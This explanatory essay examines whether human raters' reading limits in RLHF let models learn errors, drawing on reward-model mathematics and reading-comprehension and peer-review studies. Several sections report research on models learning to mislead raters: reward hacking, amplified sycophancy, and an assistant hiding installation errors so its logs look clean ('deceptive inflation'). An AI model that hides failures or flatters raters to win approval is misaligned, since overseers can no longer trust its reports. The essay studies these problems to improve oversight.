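# Does the Reading Comprehension of Human Raters Limit Feedback-Based Alignment?

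## How human ratings train a model, and where reading comes in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Paid raters read two or more of the model's responses and say which is best. The developer then adjusts the model to write more responses like the ones they chose. AI companies adopted the method to turn language models, which on their own only produce plausible continuations of a text, into assistants that answer questions and follow instructions. By 2023 it was a key part of how OpenAI trained GPT-4 and Anthropic trained Claude, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Developers now have other training signals for some of this work, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still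 describes human preferences as central to safety training, personalisation and the evaluation of models.

RLHF relies on people recognising a good answer even when they could not have written it or laid down rules for it. They usually can when the answer is a joke or a short email. When it is long or technical, recognising quality depends on whether the rater finished the text, understood it, and knew enough to notice what was wrong. Experiments can address how often raters fail at this and whether their failures limit the models that learn from them.

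### From comparisons to a trained model

The process starts with a model that can already write passable prose. A developer gives it a prompt, meaning a request together with any document the request is about, and has it write two responses. A rater reads both and chooses the better one, which is called a preference comparison. Developers can also ask for scores, corrections or written comments, and *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues) surveys the trade-offs. People find it hard to reduce a complicated answer to one score, and different people do it differently. Comparisons tend to be easier to collect, but a choice alone doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected response.

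A training run can involve a million responses, far too many for people to read. So the developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' verdicts. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model until the response that raters preferred in each comparison usually gets the higher number. The reward model can then score responses that nobody has read.

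The next step is reinforcement learning. The first model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the first model slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of text that raters saw, and its scores for very different text are unreliable.

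*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-documented early case. The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons between short summaries of posts on the forum site Reddit. Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to the original posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Ratings can therefore teach a model a good deal about quality, but these raters had only short texts to read. The summaries ran to fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the whole input to the model, including the post, to at most 512.

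### What one comparison asks of a rater

Suppose a hospital pharmacist gives a model a 4,000-word report on the trial of a new stroke-prevention drug and asks for a 150-word summary for colleagues who mostly treat patients over 75. The model writes two versions. Summary A reads smoothly and reports a fifth fewer strokes than on placebo, with mild side-effects. Summary B is clumsier and gives the same main result, but adds that patients over 75 showed no clear benefit and had more falls. Both additions are correct, and they rest on one table and one paragraph two-thirds of the way through the report. Summary B is much better for these readers.

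To see that, the rater has to read the prompt with some care, because the patients' age appears in only half a sentence and a rater who misses it has no reason to mark Summary A down. The rater also has to read the 4,000-word report. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that rate, reading the report once takes about 17 minutes without looking back, and trial statistics take longer to read than average prose.

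The two summaries take little more than a minute to read, but the rater has to check every claim in them against the report. Omissions are harder to catch than false claims, which the rater can look up. Nothing in Summary A points to the paragraph it leaves out.

Finally, the rater needs some statistical knowledge that none of the documents provides. Suppose the report gives the risk of stroke for the over-75s as 0.97 times the risk on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.21, and doesn't explain these numbers. The rater has to know that 1 would mean no difference, and that an interval extending well to either side of 1 is compatible with both benefit and harm. Without that knowledge, "no clear benefit" in Summary B looks like a mistake, since 0.97 is less than 1.

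### Four causes of a bad rating

Researchers have questioned whether raters can do this since the early years of the method. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out that safety researchers were mostly studying the machine-learning side, and they asked social scientists to run experiments on the people. They expected people to give wrong answers for reasons including bias, missing knowledge of the subject, and questions that require more thought than a person can give them. Casper and colleagues (2023) sorted the known weaknesses of RLHF into "tractable" ones, which better practice could address, and "fundamental" ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They listed limits of the raters in both categories.

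Say the rater picks Summary A. There are at least four quite different ways to arrive at that choice.

The rater may not have read most of the report, or any of it. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues draw on survey research to identify causes such as tiredness, distraction and "satisficing", or settling for a quick answer that will do. Pay can make this worse. Developers often pay by the item, as Casper and colleagues note, so a rater who spends 17 minutes on a report earns less per hour than one who spends two.

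The rater may also have read everything but misunderstood it, for example by taking the table on older patients for a table on the whole trial. Irving and Askell saw a similar mistake in an informal test of debate, a procedure in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides. The topic was a question in theoretical computer science. A layperson who had been present throughout misunderstood what the question was, and therefore picked the lying debater as the honest one. The honest debater didn't correct the misunderstanding because they never noticed it.

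A third rater follows every sentence of the report but does not know what a confidence interval is. This rater lacks background knowledge, which rereading the report would not supply. Irving and Askell give the example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law.

The fourth rater understood all of it but still prefers Summary A, because this rater thinks a summary should be clean and short and colleagues can look up the rest. That is a defensible position. Stiennon and colleagues listed clarity above accuracy in their instructions, and told raters to give more weight to items higher on the list.

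If someone showed each rater the missed paragraph and explained what it means, the first three would want to change their choice, but the fourth would not. Irving and Askell similarly define the right answer as the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think, and their biases pointed out to them. Only the first three causes are relevant to whether poor reading limits a model, since better reading would not change the fourth rater's choice. Not reading is strictly a lapse of effort rather than a failure of comprehension, but it belongs with the other two because people are most tempted to skip long and difficult texts, and the rater still ends up judging a text they don't know.

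The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Casper and colleagues class careless mistakes as tractable, since better working conditions and quality checks can address them. They class the problem as fundamental when people cannot evaluate a task even with full information and plenty of time. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two categories is not sharp.

The finished dataset records the same preference for all four raters, A over B. Adding a second rater is of limited help, because two people who both skipped the paragraph on older patients will agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not uniquely determine what an agent wants and how well it pursues it, even if we favour the simplest explanation. This general result fits raters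 well, because someone who wants accurate summaries but overlooks omissions can make exactly the same choices as someone who reads perfectly and wants short ones. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a comprehension question or a record of reading time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) still tried to sort the causes after the fact in *Diverging Preferences*. They examined pairs of responses that raters had disagreed about, drawn from two preference datasets, and concluded that matters like length, complexity or a vague prompt had influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. This is good evidence that the fourth cause is common, but weaker evidence that the others are rare, because the researchers worked from the responses and could not see what each rater had understood. A rater who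 chose the simpler explanation because they couldn't understand the harder one would be counted as preferring simplicity. Errors that every rater missed produced no disagreement, so they never entered the sample.

Ghafouri and colleagues instead looked at repeated ratings. In PRISM, a public collection of rated conversations with chatbots, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 cases to the rater having no real preference and 14 to a preference made up on the spot. Only four looked like confusion or careless reading. In one of those four, a response that just repeated the prompt got 47 points one time and 1 point another. Some of the exchanges were as short as "Hello" and a greeting in return, which leaves little to misread, so the low count does not generalize to 4,000-word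 reports. This check isn't possible with more widely used datasets, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

### Correct, approved, and predicted to be approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. For Summary A, these are whether it is correct for its intended readers, whether raters approve of it, and whether the reward model predicts that they will. The developer wants correctness, but establishing it typically takes careful experts working without a time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. Approval comes from individual people who are short of time. Predicted approval is the cheap automatic substitute, and it is the only one of the three that reinforcement learning optimizes directly.

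The reward model is imperfect, so the approval it predicts can drift away from raters' actual approval. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against their reward model produced summaries that raters liked better, but with heavier training the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to raters' preferences. The reward model also favored longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the team's larger reward model scored it higher 63% of the time. People notice faults like these as soon as they look at the output, and more comparisons slowly reduce them. Doubling the data made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

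Raters' reading comprehension affects the other gap, between approval and correctness. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters does not narrow it. If most raters prefer Summary A, a perfect predictor of raters will give it the higher score. Ordinary testing may not expose the problem, because developers commonly test the finished model by asking people whether they approve of its output. Casper and colleagues warn that training and evaluation will then tend to fail in the same places.

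### Three possible answers

Misreading could be harmless noise. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularised the method, assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Its raters watched short video clips and had nothing to read, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the 2017 paper never said where the 10% came from. Still, if misreadings are random, the better summary wins more often than it loses, and enough comparisons will show which one is better. The Reddit data give this some support. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority verdict of three raters 77%, roughly as expected if part of the error was random.

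Raters may also tend to misread in the same direction, and a model can learn that bias. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of why people label the same text differently, separates random from systematic variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. If most people miss an omission deep in a report, and most find smooth prose convincing, adding raters will only confirm the mistake. Training would then encourage reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Wen and colleagues state a testable version of this hypothesis, which is that a model trained this way should gain more in approval than in correctness.

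The third possibility is a ceiling. Past some level of difficulty, raters may be unable to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and then their choices hold no information about correctness for a model to learn from. Training could keep improving tone and layout while accuracy stayed the same. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that an inaccurate summary of a news article is easy to notice because "one simply has to read the original article", and they expected the problem to come later, with more capable systems and subtler mistakes.

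More than one of these answers can be true. Misreading might be noise on a Reddit post, a bias on a drug trial and a ceiling on a proof in number theory. But the answers predict different things. If misreading is noise, adding raters of the same kind should fix it. If it is a bias, the trained model should make more of the errors that raters tend to miss. If it is a ceiling, more ratings from the same people should not improve accuracy, and only raters who can read the material better, or who have help with it, should.

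## When misreadings cancel out and when a model learns them

Whether a misreading does lasting harm depends on how the developer turns choices into scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a single number for its quality and links the numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B, and r_A and r_B are the two responses' scores. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the gap r_A − r_B into a probability. Equal scores give 0.50. The gap equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. If A wins nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. Training a reward model means finding scores whose gaps match the raters' choices.

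Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) point out in *BA-DPO* that the formula treats every comparison as a "noisy but unbiased" measurement of quality. It also assumes that all raters share one set of scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes a common relaxation, which multiplies the gap in scores by a separate number for each rater. The number is large for raters whose choices follow the scores closely and near zero for raters who guess. This describes a careless reader well enough, but not a reader who is reliably fooled by smooth prose.

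### Random slips

Suppose a careful reader would pick A with probability p, but on a fraction ε of comparisons a slip reverses the choice, whatever the responses contain. The dataset then records a win for A in two situations. Either the rater preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did:

recorded rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p = 0.90 and ε = 0.20, A's recorded rate is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.74. The log-odds fall by more than half, from about 2.2 to 1.05. A still wins most recorded comparisons, and would at any ε below one half, because 1 − 2ε stays positive. *ROPO* (2024) derives an equivalent formula for direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative to RLHF that trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

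*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the learned scores rank every pair correctly, ideal training against them improves on the starting model, even if the gaps between scores are the wrong size. A developer who knows ε can also restore the gaps. For example, subtracting 0.20 from 0.74 and dividing by 0.60 gives back 0.90. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds a correction of this kind into training.

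More data can then make up for the slips. Slips multiply A's margin over a coin toss by 1 − 2ε, and for close calls the number of comparisons needed to detect that margin grows with the inverse square of the margin. At ε = 0.20 the developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons as it would without slips. At 0.45 it needs a hundred times as many, and at 0.50 no number is enough, because the choices no longer depend on quality.

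Random error can also do harm below the ceiling if it affects some qualities more than others. Suppose careful readers would prefer the better-toned of two otherwise equal responses 90% of the time, and would prefer the more accurate one just as often. Tone is easy to judge, so raters misjudge only 5% of those comparisons. Accuracy takes more work to judge, so they misjudge 40%. The recorded preference rates are then 86% for tone and 58% for accuracy, which give reward gaps of about 1.8 and 0.32. A reward model that adds these up will score a pleasant, inaccurate response far above a clumsy, accurate one, though careful readers would have called it a tie. This happens even though none of the raters is biased towards inaccuracy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores under-represent factuality, although raters who care less about factuality would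 produce the same result.

### Errors that lean one way

Now suppose raters can check 30% of pairs and pick the more confident response on the rest. When a confident answer is wrong and a hedged one is right, they choose correctly only if they can check. The wrong answer therefore wins 70% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it about 0.85 higher. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct this error. It only makes the estimate of the 70% more precise, to within about nine percentage points with a hundred comparisons and about one with ten thousand.

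These raters can have high average accuracy because they always choose the confident answer when it is right. If it is right in 80% of pairs, and they choose correctly in 30% of the rest, their overall accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 86%. Raters whose only errors are random slips on one pair in five score 80%, so a developer who hired on average accuracy would hire the wrong group.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies the raters' preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an idealised analysis in which training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(Δr/λ), where Δr is the difference in their rewards and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one 70% of the time, and the model starts out giving the two equally often, then with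 λ at 0.25 the odds become about 30 to 1, and the trained model gives the wrong answer 97% of the time.

Ferrara and colleagues found a similar result with simulated raters. They added signatures to responses and gave sixty simulated raters a bias towards certain kinds of name. DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of name to 0.96 in a model that had started out balanced.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a model learns a bias of this sort. They studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Under light training, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, that depends on the log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing response, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response.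 Agreement can therefore win most pairs and still earn a lower average reward. If it wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth, the average favours correction, because the tenth pair's log-odds outweigh those of the other nine combined.

Shapira and colleagues also tested existing reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each question. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. They suggest that raters may contribute to this because they like supportive answers or because they share the user's misconception. Only the misconception is a failure of knowledge, and the reward scores don't show which explanation applies.

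Some of a model's bias toward surface features may not come from its raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features of responses had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences, but −0.12 with people's. A model's preference for padding is therefore weak evidence that its raters misread anything.

### More raters

Majority voting is the obvious remedy for individual mistakes, but it helps only if raters are right more than half the time. If they are right less often than that, voting lowers accuracy, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. But if five independent raters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 such raters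 would be right about 2% of the time.

The calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which is false if they all miss the same paragraph. Suppose raters are 90% accurate on three-quarters of items and 10% accurate on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of three is now right only 74% of the time, and no panel, however large, exceeds 75%. The reading test QuALITY includes items like these, which most readers got wrong under time pressure.

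Correlated judgements also make a dataset less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share working conditions. If judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. They use 0.1 as an illustration because they know of no direct measurement among RLHF raters. They distinguish this loss of precision from bias. Averaging will not remove a bias that most raters share, even if they all work independently.

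### Raters who see only part of what matters

Confidence is only one of the things a rater can rely on instead of facts they haven't checked. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem. In its model, the rater observes only part of what an AI system does and forms a belief about the rest. The rater then chooses according to Bradley-Terry, using the value they expect under this belief instead of the true value. If the developer ignores this difference, training maximises how good the behaviour looks to someone with those beliefs.

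Write J for the true average value of the system's behaviour and J_obs for its apparent value. They differ by the rater's mistakes:

J_obs = J + average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose that the system with the highest J_obs does not have the highest J, and that the system with the highest J does not have the highest J_obs. The first system then looks better than the second but is worse, so raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, in which the system gains approval by making raters overrate it more. They call the second overjustification, in which the system corrects raters' low opinion of its work but makes the work worse. Neither definition requires intent. They prove that at least one of the two must occur if the system's behaviour fully determines what the rater observes, with no element of chance.

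Their two examples involve an assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a component, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, training favours hiding. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a suspicious rater assumes the assistant skipped the step. Training then favours a long log, even though nobody wants to read it.

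Similar problems arise with written summaries. A trusting rater who hasn't read the drug trial rewards a summary that leaves out the awkward table, while a suspicious rater rewards one with so many quotations and caveats that a busy pharmacist stops reading.

The theory assumes one rater with fixed values and unlimited comparisons, so it shows which way training pushes a model but not how far a real model moves. It applies to reading because a paragraph the rater skipped affects the choice in the same way as one the rater never received. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to raters who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who has a complete proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

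### Correcting for known errors

A developer who knew what a rater believed could interpret the rater's choice in light of that belief. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which people watching a video thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball, when the hand was only in front of it. Taken at face value, their approval would reward the robot for hovering, but a developer who knew about their mistake could infer that they wanted the ball grasped. Likewise, if a rater picks the smoother drug summary believing it is complete, the choice shows a preference for completeness.

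Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the installation tasks with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four. A version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. This version can still fail because, when two outcomes look identical to the rater, the rater's choices reveal only the outcomes' average value under the rater's beliefs, no matter how many choices are collected. They proved that where no such ambiguity remains, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors about the rater's values.

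Lang and Forré show that a developer doesn't need to know raters' beliefs exactly if it has a flexible enough model that includes them as one possibility. They suggest building one from a large AI model, but have not tested the idea. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which raters' beliefs about an AI agent's abilities affected their choices, and simple interventions changed those beliefs.

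Another approach infers reliability from the raters' choices alone. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates both each rater's error pattern and the preference most likely behind their conflicting choices. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a trust value that can go negative, which reverses the choices of a rater who is consistently wrong. In simulations with a reliable majority, the method got the direction right about 99% of the time. But reversing every trust value and every score fits the data equally well, so the method has to assume that most raters are reliable. If most of them misread in the same way, it would keep their choices and reverse those of the careful readers.

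Ferrara and colleagues proved a related limit. A developer can learn from raters' choices how much more one rater favours a feature than another does, but not how much they all overvalue it on average. If every rater's bias towards confident answers rose and the true value of confidence fell by the same amount, no choice would change. The developer therefore has to name the feature and decide how common it should be. Once that was done, the researchers' correction removed 81–95% of the shift that planted biases caused. With real raters who favoured longer answers, it removed about half of the lengthening. Raters' choices can't settle whether all of the lengthening was a fault.

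Information from outside the choices can help distinguish a misreading from a real preference. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that passively recorded choices are not enough to identify a user's bias, and that identifying it requires an intervention. For a reading error, that could mean showing raters the paragraph they missed and asking them to choose again. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their real values. In a setting where unreliable feedback was likely, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than models trained with existing methods.

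Breaking the task into smaller checks may prevent some of the errors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove limits on how often a fallible person will accept a false claim after a series of small checks. The limits require bounds on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out wrongly. This is feasible for a conference schedule with a list of 50 requirements, because if the schedule breaks any of them, checking one at random will reveal a problem at least one time in 50. The same method doesn't work for omissions in a summary, because there is no such list of what the summary should include.

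### What to measure

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether misreadings will cancel out or be learned by the model. The raters who scored 86% overall were right on only 30% of the pairs where confidence and correctness conflicted. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy on hard items separately. When raters choose between two responses, adding more raters helps only if their accuracy is above 50%, and below that it makes the result worse.

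The effect of raters' errors also depends on whether they track a feature of the text that the model can produce. If the developer shuffles the order of responses, a model can't learn anything from a rater's habit of clicking the left-hand one, but a rater's weakness for fluent, confident or selectively incomplete text can teach it to write that way more often, as long as it sometimes does already. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect of training on a feature scales with q(1 − q), where q is the share of the original model's responses that have it, so biased ratings do little to amplify confident falsehoods in a model that almost never writes them. An experimenter can test for this weakness by comparing raters' accuracy when the wrong response is the more polished one with their accuracy when it isn't. Similar error rates would suggest noise, a large difference would suggest bias,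 and scores near 50% in both conditions would suggest a ceiling.

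## Tests of how well people understand long and technical texts

To measure how accurately people read, an experimenter needs a text and a question with a trustworthy answer. Establishing that answer takes the most work when the text is long, because somebody has to read all of it. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had people do that reading. Their multiple-choice test has 6,737 questions about 381 English texts, mostly old science-fiction stories, with some magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words. They built the test for language models but also tested people on it, and researchers later used it for experiments on debate.

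### Reading a story and searching it for 45 seconds

Twenty-two freelance writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, wrote the questions, each with four possible answers. Forty-five crowdworkers who had passed a reading test then answered them under two conditions.

In the timed condition, a worker read the question and the options, then pressed a button to reveal the text for 40 seconds, long enough to skim or run a keyword search. The worker then had five more seconds to choose an answer. Five workers attempted each question this way. In the untimed condition, a worker read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. Three to five workers answered each question. The researchers treated the majority vote of these workers and the question's writer as the correct answer, or gold label.

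Individual workers agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time when they had time to read, but only 48.2% of the time when they had 45 seconds. Guessing would give 25%. The majority answer under the time limit was wrong on 49.9% of the questions. The researchers invited the same pool of workers to both tasks, so the gap is mostly due to reading time rather than to who took part.

The 91.2% is slightly inflated because each worker's own vote helped to set the gold label. To avoid this problem, Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions on 20 of the texts to new readers, three per question, whose answers did not count towards the label. The majority answer of the three was right 93.5% of the time overall, 97.0% on questions that most timed workers had answered correctly, and 89.1% on those that most timed workers had missed, which the researchers call the hard half.

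These figures are weak evidence that readers share some of their mistakes. If three readers were each right 91.2% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority would be right 97.8% of the time. The new readers may have been individually weaker, since independent readers at about 85% would also produce a majority score of 93.5%. But the drop on the hard half suggests some errors cluster on the same questions.

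### How the test selected its questions and its readers

The 49.9% is not an estimate of how often skimmers misjudge ordinary text, because the writers had a financial reason to write questions that skimmers would get wrong. They earned $12.50 for ten questions, plus $1.20 for each clear question that most timed workers got wrong and most untimed workers got right. The hard half consists, by definition, of questions that the timed majority missed, so citing it as proof that skimming fails would be circular. However, people who had read everything also scored about eight percentage points lower on those questions.

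The selection of questions and workers raised the untimed scores too. Pang and colleagues dropped 12% of the questions because the untimed workers reached no majority or mostly thought the question was ambiguous or unanswerable. They also removed 11 workers whose accuracy fell below 75% in any round, discarded their answers from that round, and had other people redo them. If a worker disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of a text's questions, someone else redid that text as well. The 91.2% score therefore comes from people who passed a reading test, stayed accurate, and answered questions with one clear answer, whereas raters who compare two chatbot responses also have to judge ambiguous items.

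The low timed scores don't seem to be due to a lack of effort. The researchers mixed in easy questions that a quick search could answer, and workers got 83.8% of those right. The workers also improved with practice, from 39.5% on the ordinary questions in the first round to 58.4% in the last.

The workers probably got some answers right without relying much on the text. A language model given only the questions and options scored 43%, so the options evidently contained clues. A worker who had run out of time could pick whichever answer sounded most plausible. A rater who hasn't finished the source can likewise pick whichever of two summaries sounds more plausible.

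Most questions, even in the hard half, didn't depend on the whole story. Workers with no time limit judged that only 26% of hard questions needed a third of the text or more, against 22% of easy ones. The relevant part was usually a paragraph or two, and the difficulty was finding it and recognising that it mattered. Searching for words from the answers was little help, since picking the option that shared the most words with the text was right 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

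### How much of a story fits into the time

Brysbaert puts the average silent reading rate for English fiction at 260 words a minute, a little faster than for non-fiction because the words are shorter. Most adults fall between 200 and 320. The review also quotes an older estimate of 650 words a minute for scanning, which means looking for particular words without trying to follow the text. For a 4,000-word story that gives:

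| Time | Average reader | Most adults | Scanning for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 195 words (5%) | 150–240 words | 490 words (12%) |
| 3 minutes | 780 words (20%) | 600–960 words | 1,950 words (49%) |
| 20 minutes | all of it, with 4½ minutes left | all of it, with up to 7½ minutes left | all of it, three times over |

Reading the whole story in 45 seconds would require a speed of more than 5,300 words a minute. Brysbaert cites eye-movement research showing that even 1,000 words a minute is impossible without severe loss of understanding. The timed workers must therefore have skipped all but a few fragments of the stories, rather than reading them in full but badly.

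In three minutes, a rater who started from the top would get through a fifth of the story, though they may feel they have looked at the comparison properly. In the drug-trial example, the finding about older patients was two-thirds of the way into a 4,000-word report. A rater scanning at full speed from the first page would run out of time well before reaching it, so they could find it in that time only if they knew what to search for.

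In twenty minutes, the average reader can finish the story and have a few minutes left for the two responses. Someone reading at 200 words a minute would have no time left for them, and people reading in a second language tend to be slower than native speakers. Non-fiction leaves even less time. At 175 words a minute, the bottom of the usual range, a reader needs 23 minutes for 4,000 words.

### Technical questions

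QuALITY tests little specialist knowledge. Pang and colleagues told writers they could skip any text that was very technical or relied on unfamiliar cultural knowledge. Good scores on QuALITY therefore show little about whether a rater could follow a proof or a clinical trial.

The 448 multiple-choice questions in GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, require advanced biology, physics or chemistry, but they are short, so stamina and reading speed hardly matter. Specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", meaning that a capable person from outside the field should not be able to find the answer online. People with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, while skilled non-experts with web access got 34%, according to *All evaluations*, a guide to AI tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark* adds that the non-experts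 had more than 30 minutes of unrestricted web access, and that the specialists' score rises to 74% after discounting identified mistakes.

Random guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%. If the non-experts were always right when they knew the answer and guessed blindly otherwise, a score of 34% means they knew the answer to about 12% of the questions. This result is the clearest human evidence for a limit on what raters can judge. More time or better pay would probably not have raised the score much, because they had already spent half an hour with a search engine and lacked the training.

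There are two reasons not to apply the 34% directly to raters. First, GPQA chose questions that outsiders would fail, just as QuALITY chose questions that skimmers would fail, so the figure reflects the hardest technical work. Second, GPQA asked people to find the answer, whereas a rater judges answers that a model has already written. A worked solution can help the rater, since following an argument is often easier than inventing it, but it can also mislead them.

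For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) created materials that could show which effect is larger. They took the 198 hardest GPQA questions and hired 20 specialists, most with PhDs, to prepare one sound and one deceptive solution for each. The specialists tried to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. But the researchers tested only language models on the finished pairs, so they did not measure how often people would fall for the deceptive solutions.

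Their work also provided a check on GPQA's answer key. The specialists disagreed with the key on seven of the 198 questions, which Recchia and colleagues marked as unreliable. A key that specialists dispute about 4% of the time is good enough to show that non-experts do badly, but it is less useful for distinguishing between two people who both score around 95%.

### Whether reviewers notice planted errors

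In QuALITY and GPQA, people answer specific questions, so they know what to think about. A rater has only the finished text and has to notice without being prompted that something in it is wrong. Peer reviewers, the researchers who judge a scientific paper before publication, have nearly the same task, and medical journals have tested them by planting errors in papers.

In the best-known experiment, researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three already peer-reviewed reports of randomised trials. They sent the altered reports to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each one. On average, they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about a third at best, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*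 notes that in several experiments of this type no reviewer found every error, and some found none.

For the report with the lowest average score, the standard deviation of reviewers' scores (a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average) was 1.9 errors. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of catching each error. Some reviewers were evidently much more thorough or more skilled than others, though one can't tell which from the scores.

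Rushing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers a trial in which *BMJ* reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on a manuscript, or 117 if they had received training. Few comparison tasks could give a rater that much time.

Reviewers also miss naturally occurring gaps in manuscripts. A study cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* found that reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compares reviews of 119 trial manuscripts with the judgement of two specialists in systematic reviews. The comparison covered whether each manuscript adequately reported nine important aspects of the trial. The usual peer review agreed with the specialists on an average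 of 5.03 of the nine, and tossing a coin for each would average 4.5. Early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial, but had an online checklist and a short training module, averaged 6.39.

The novices almost certainly didn't understand trials better than the journals' usual reviewers, but they had a checklist showing them where to look, much as QuALITY's questions do. This suggests that reviewers could understand much of what they miss if they were directed to it. Another explanation is that some of the usual reviewers saw the gaps and didn't think them worth mentioning.

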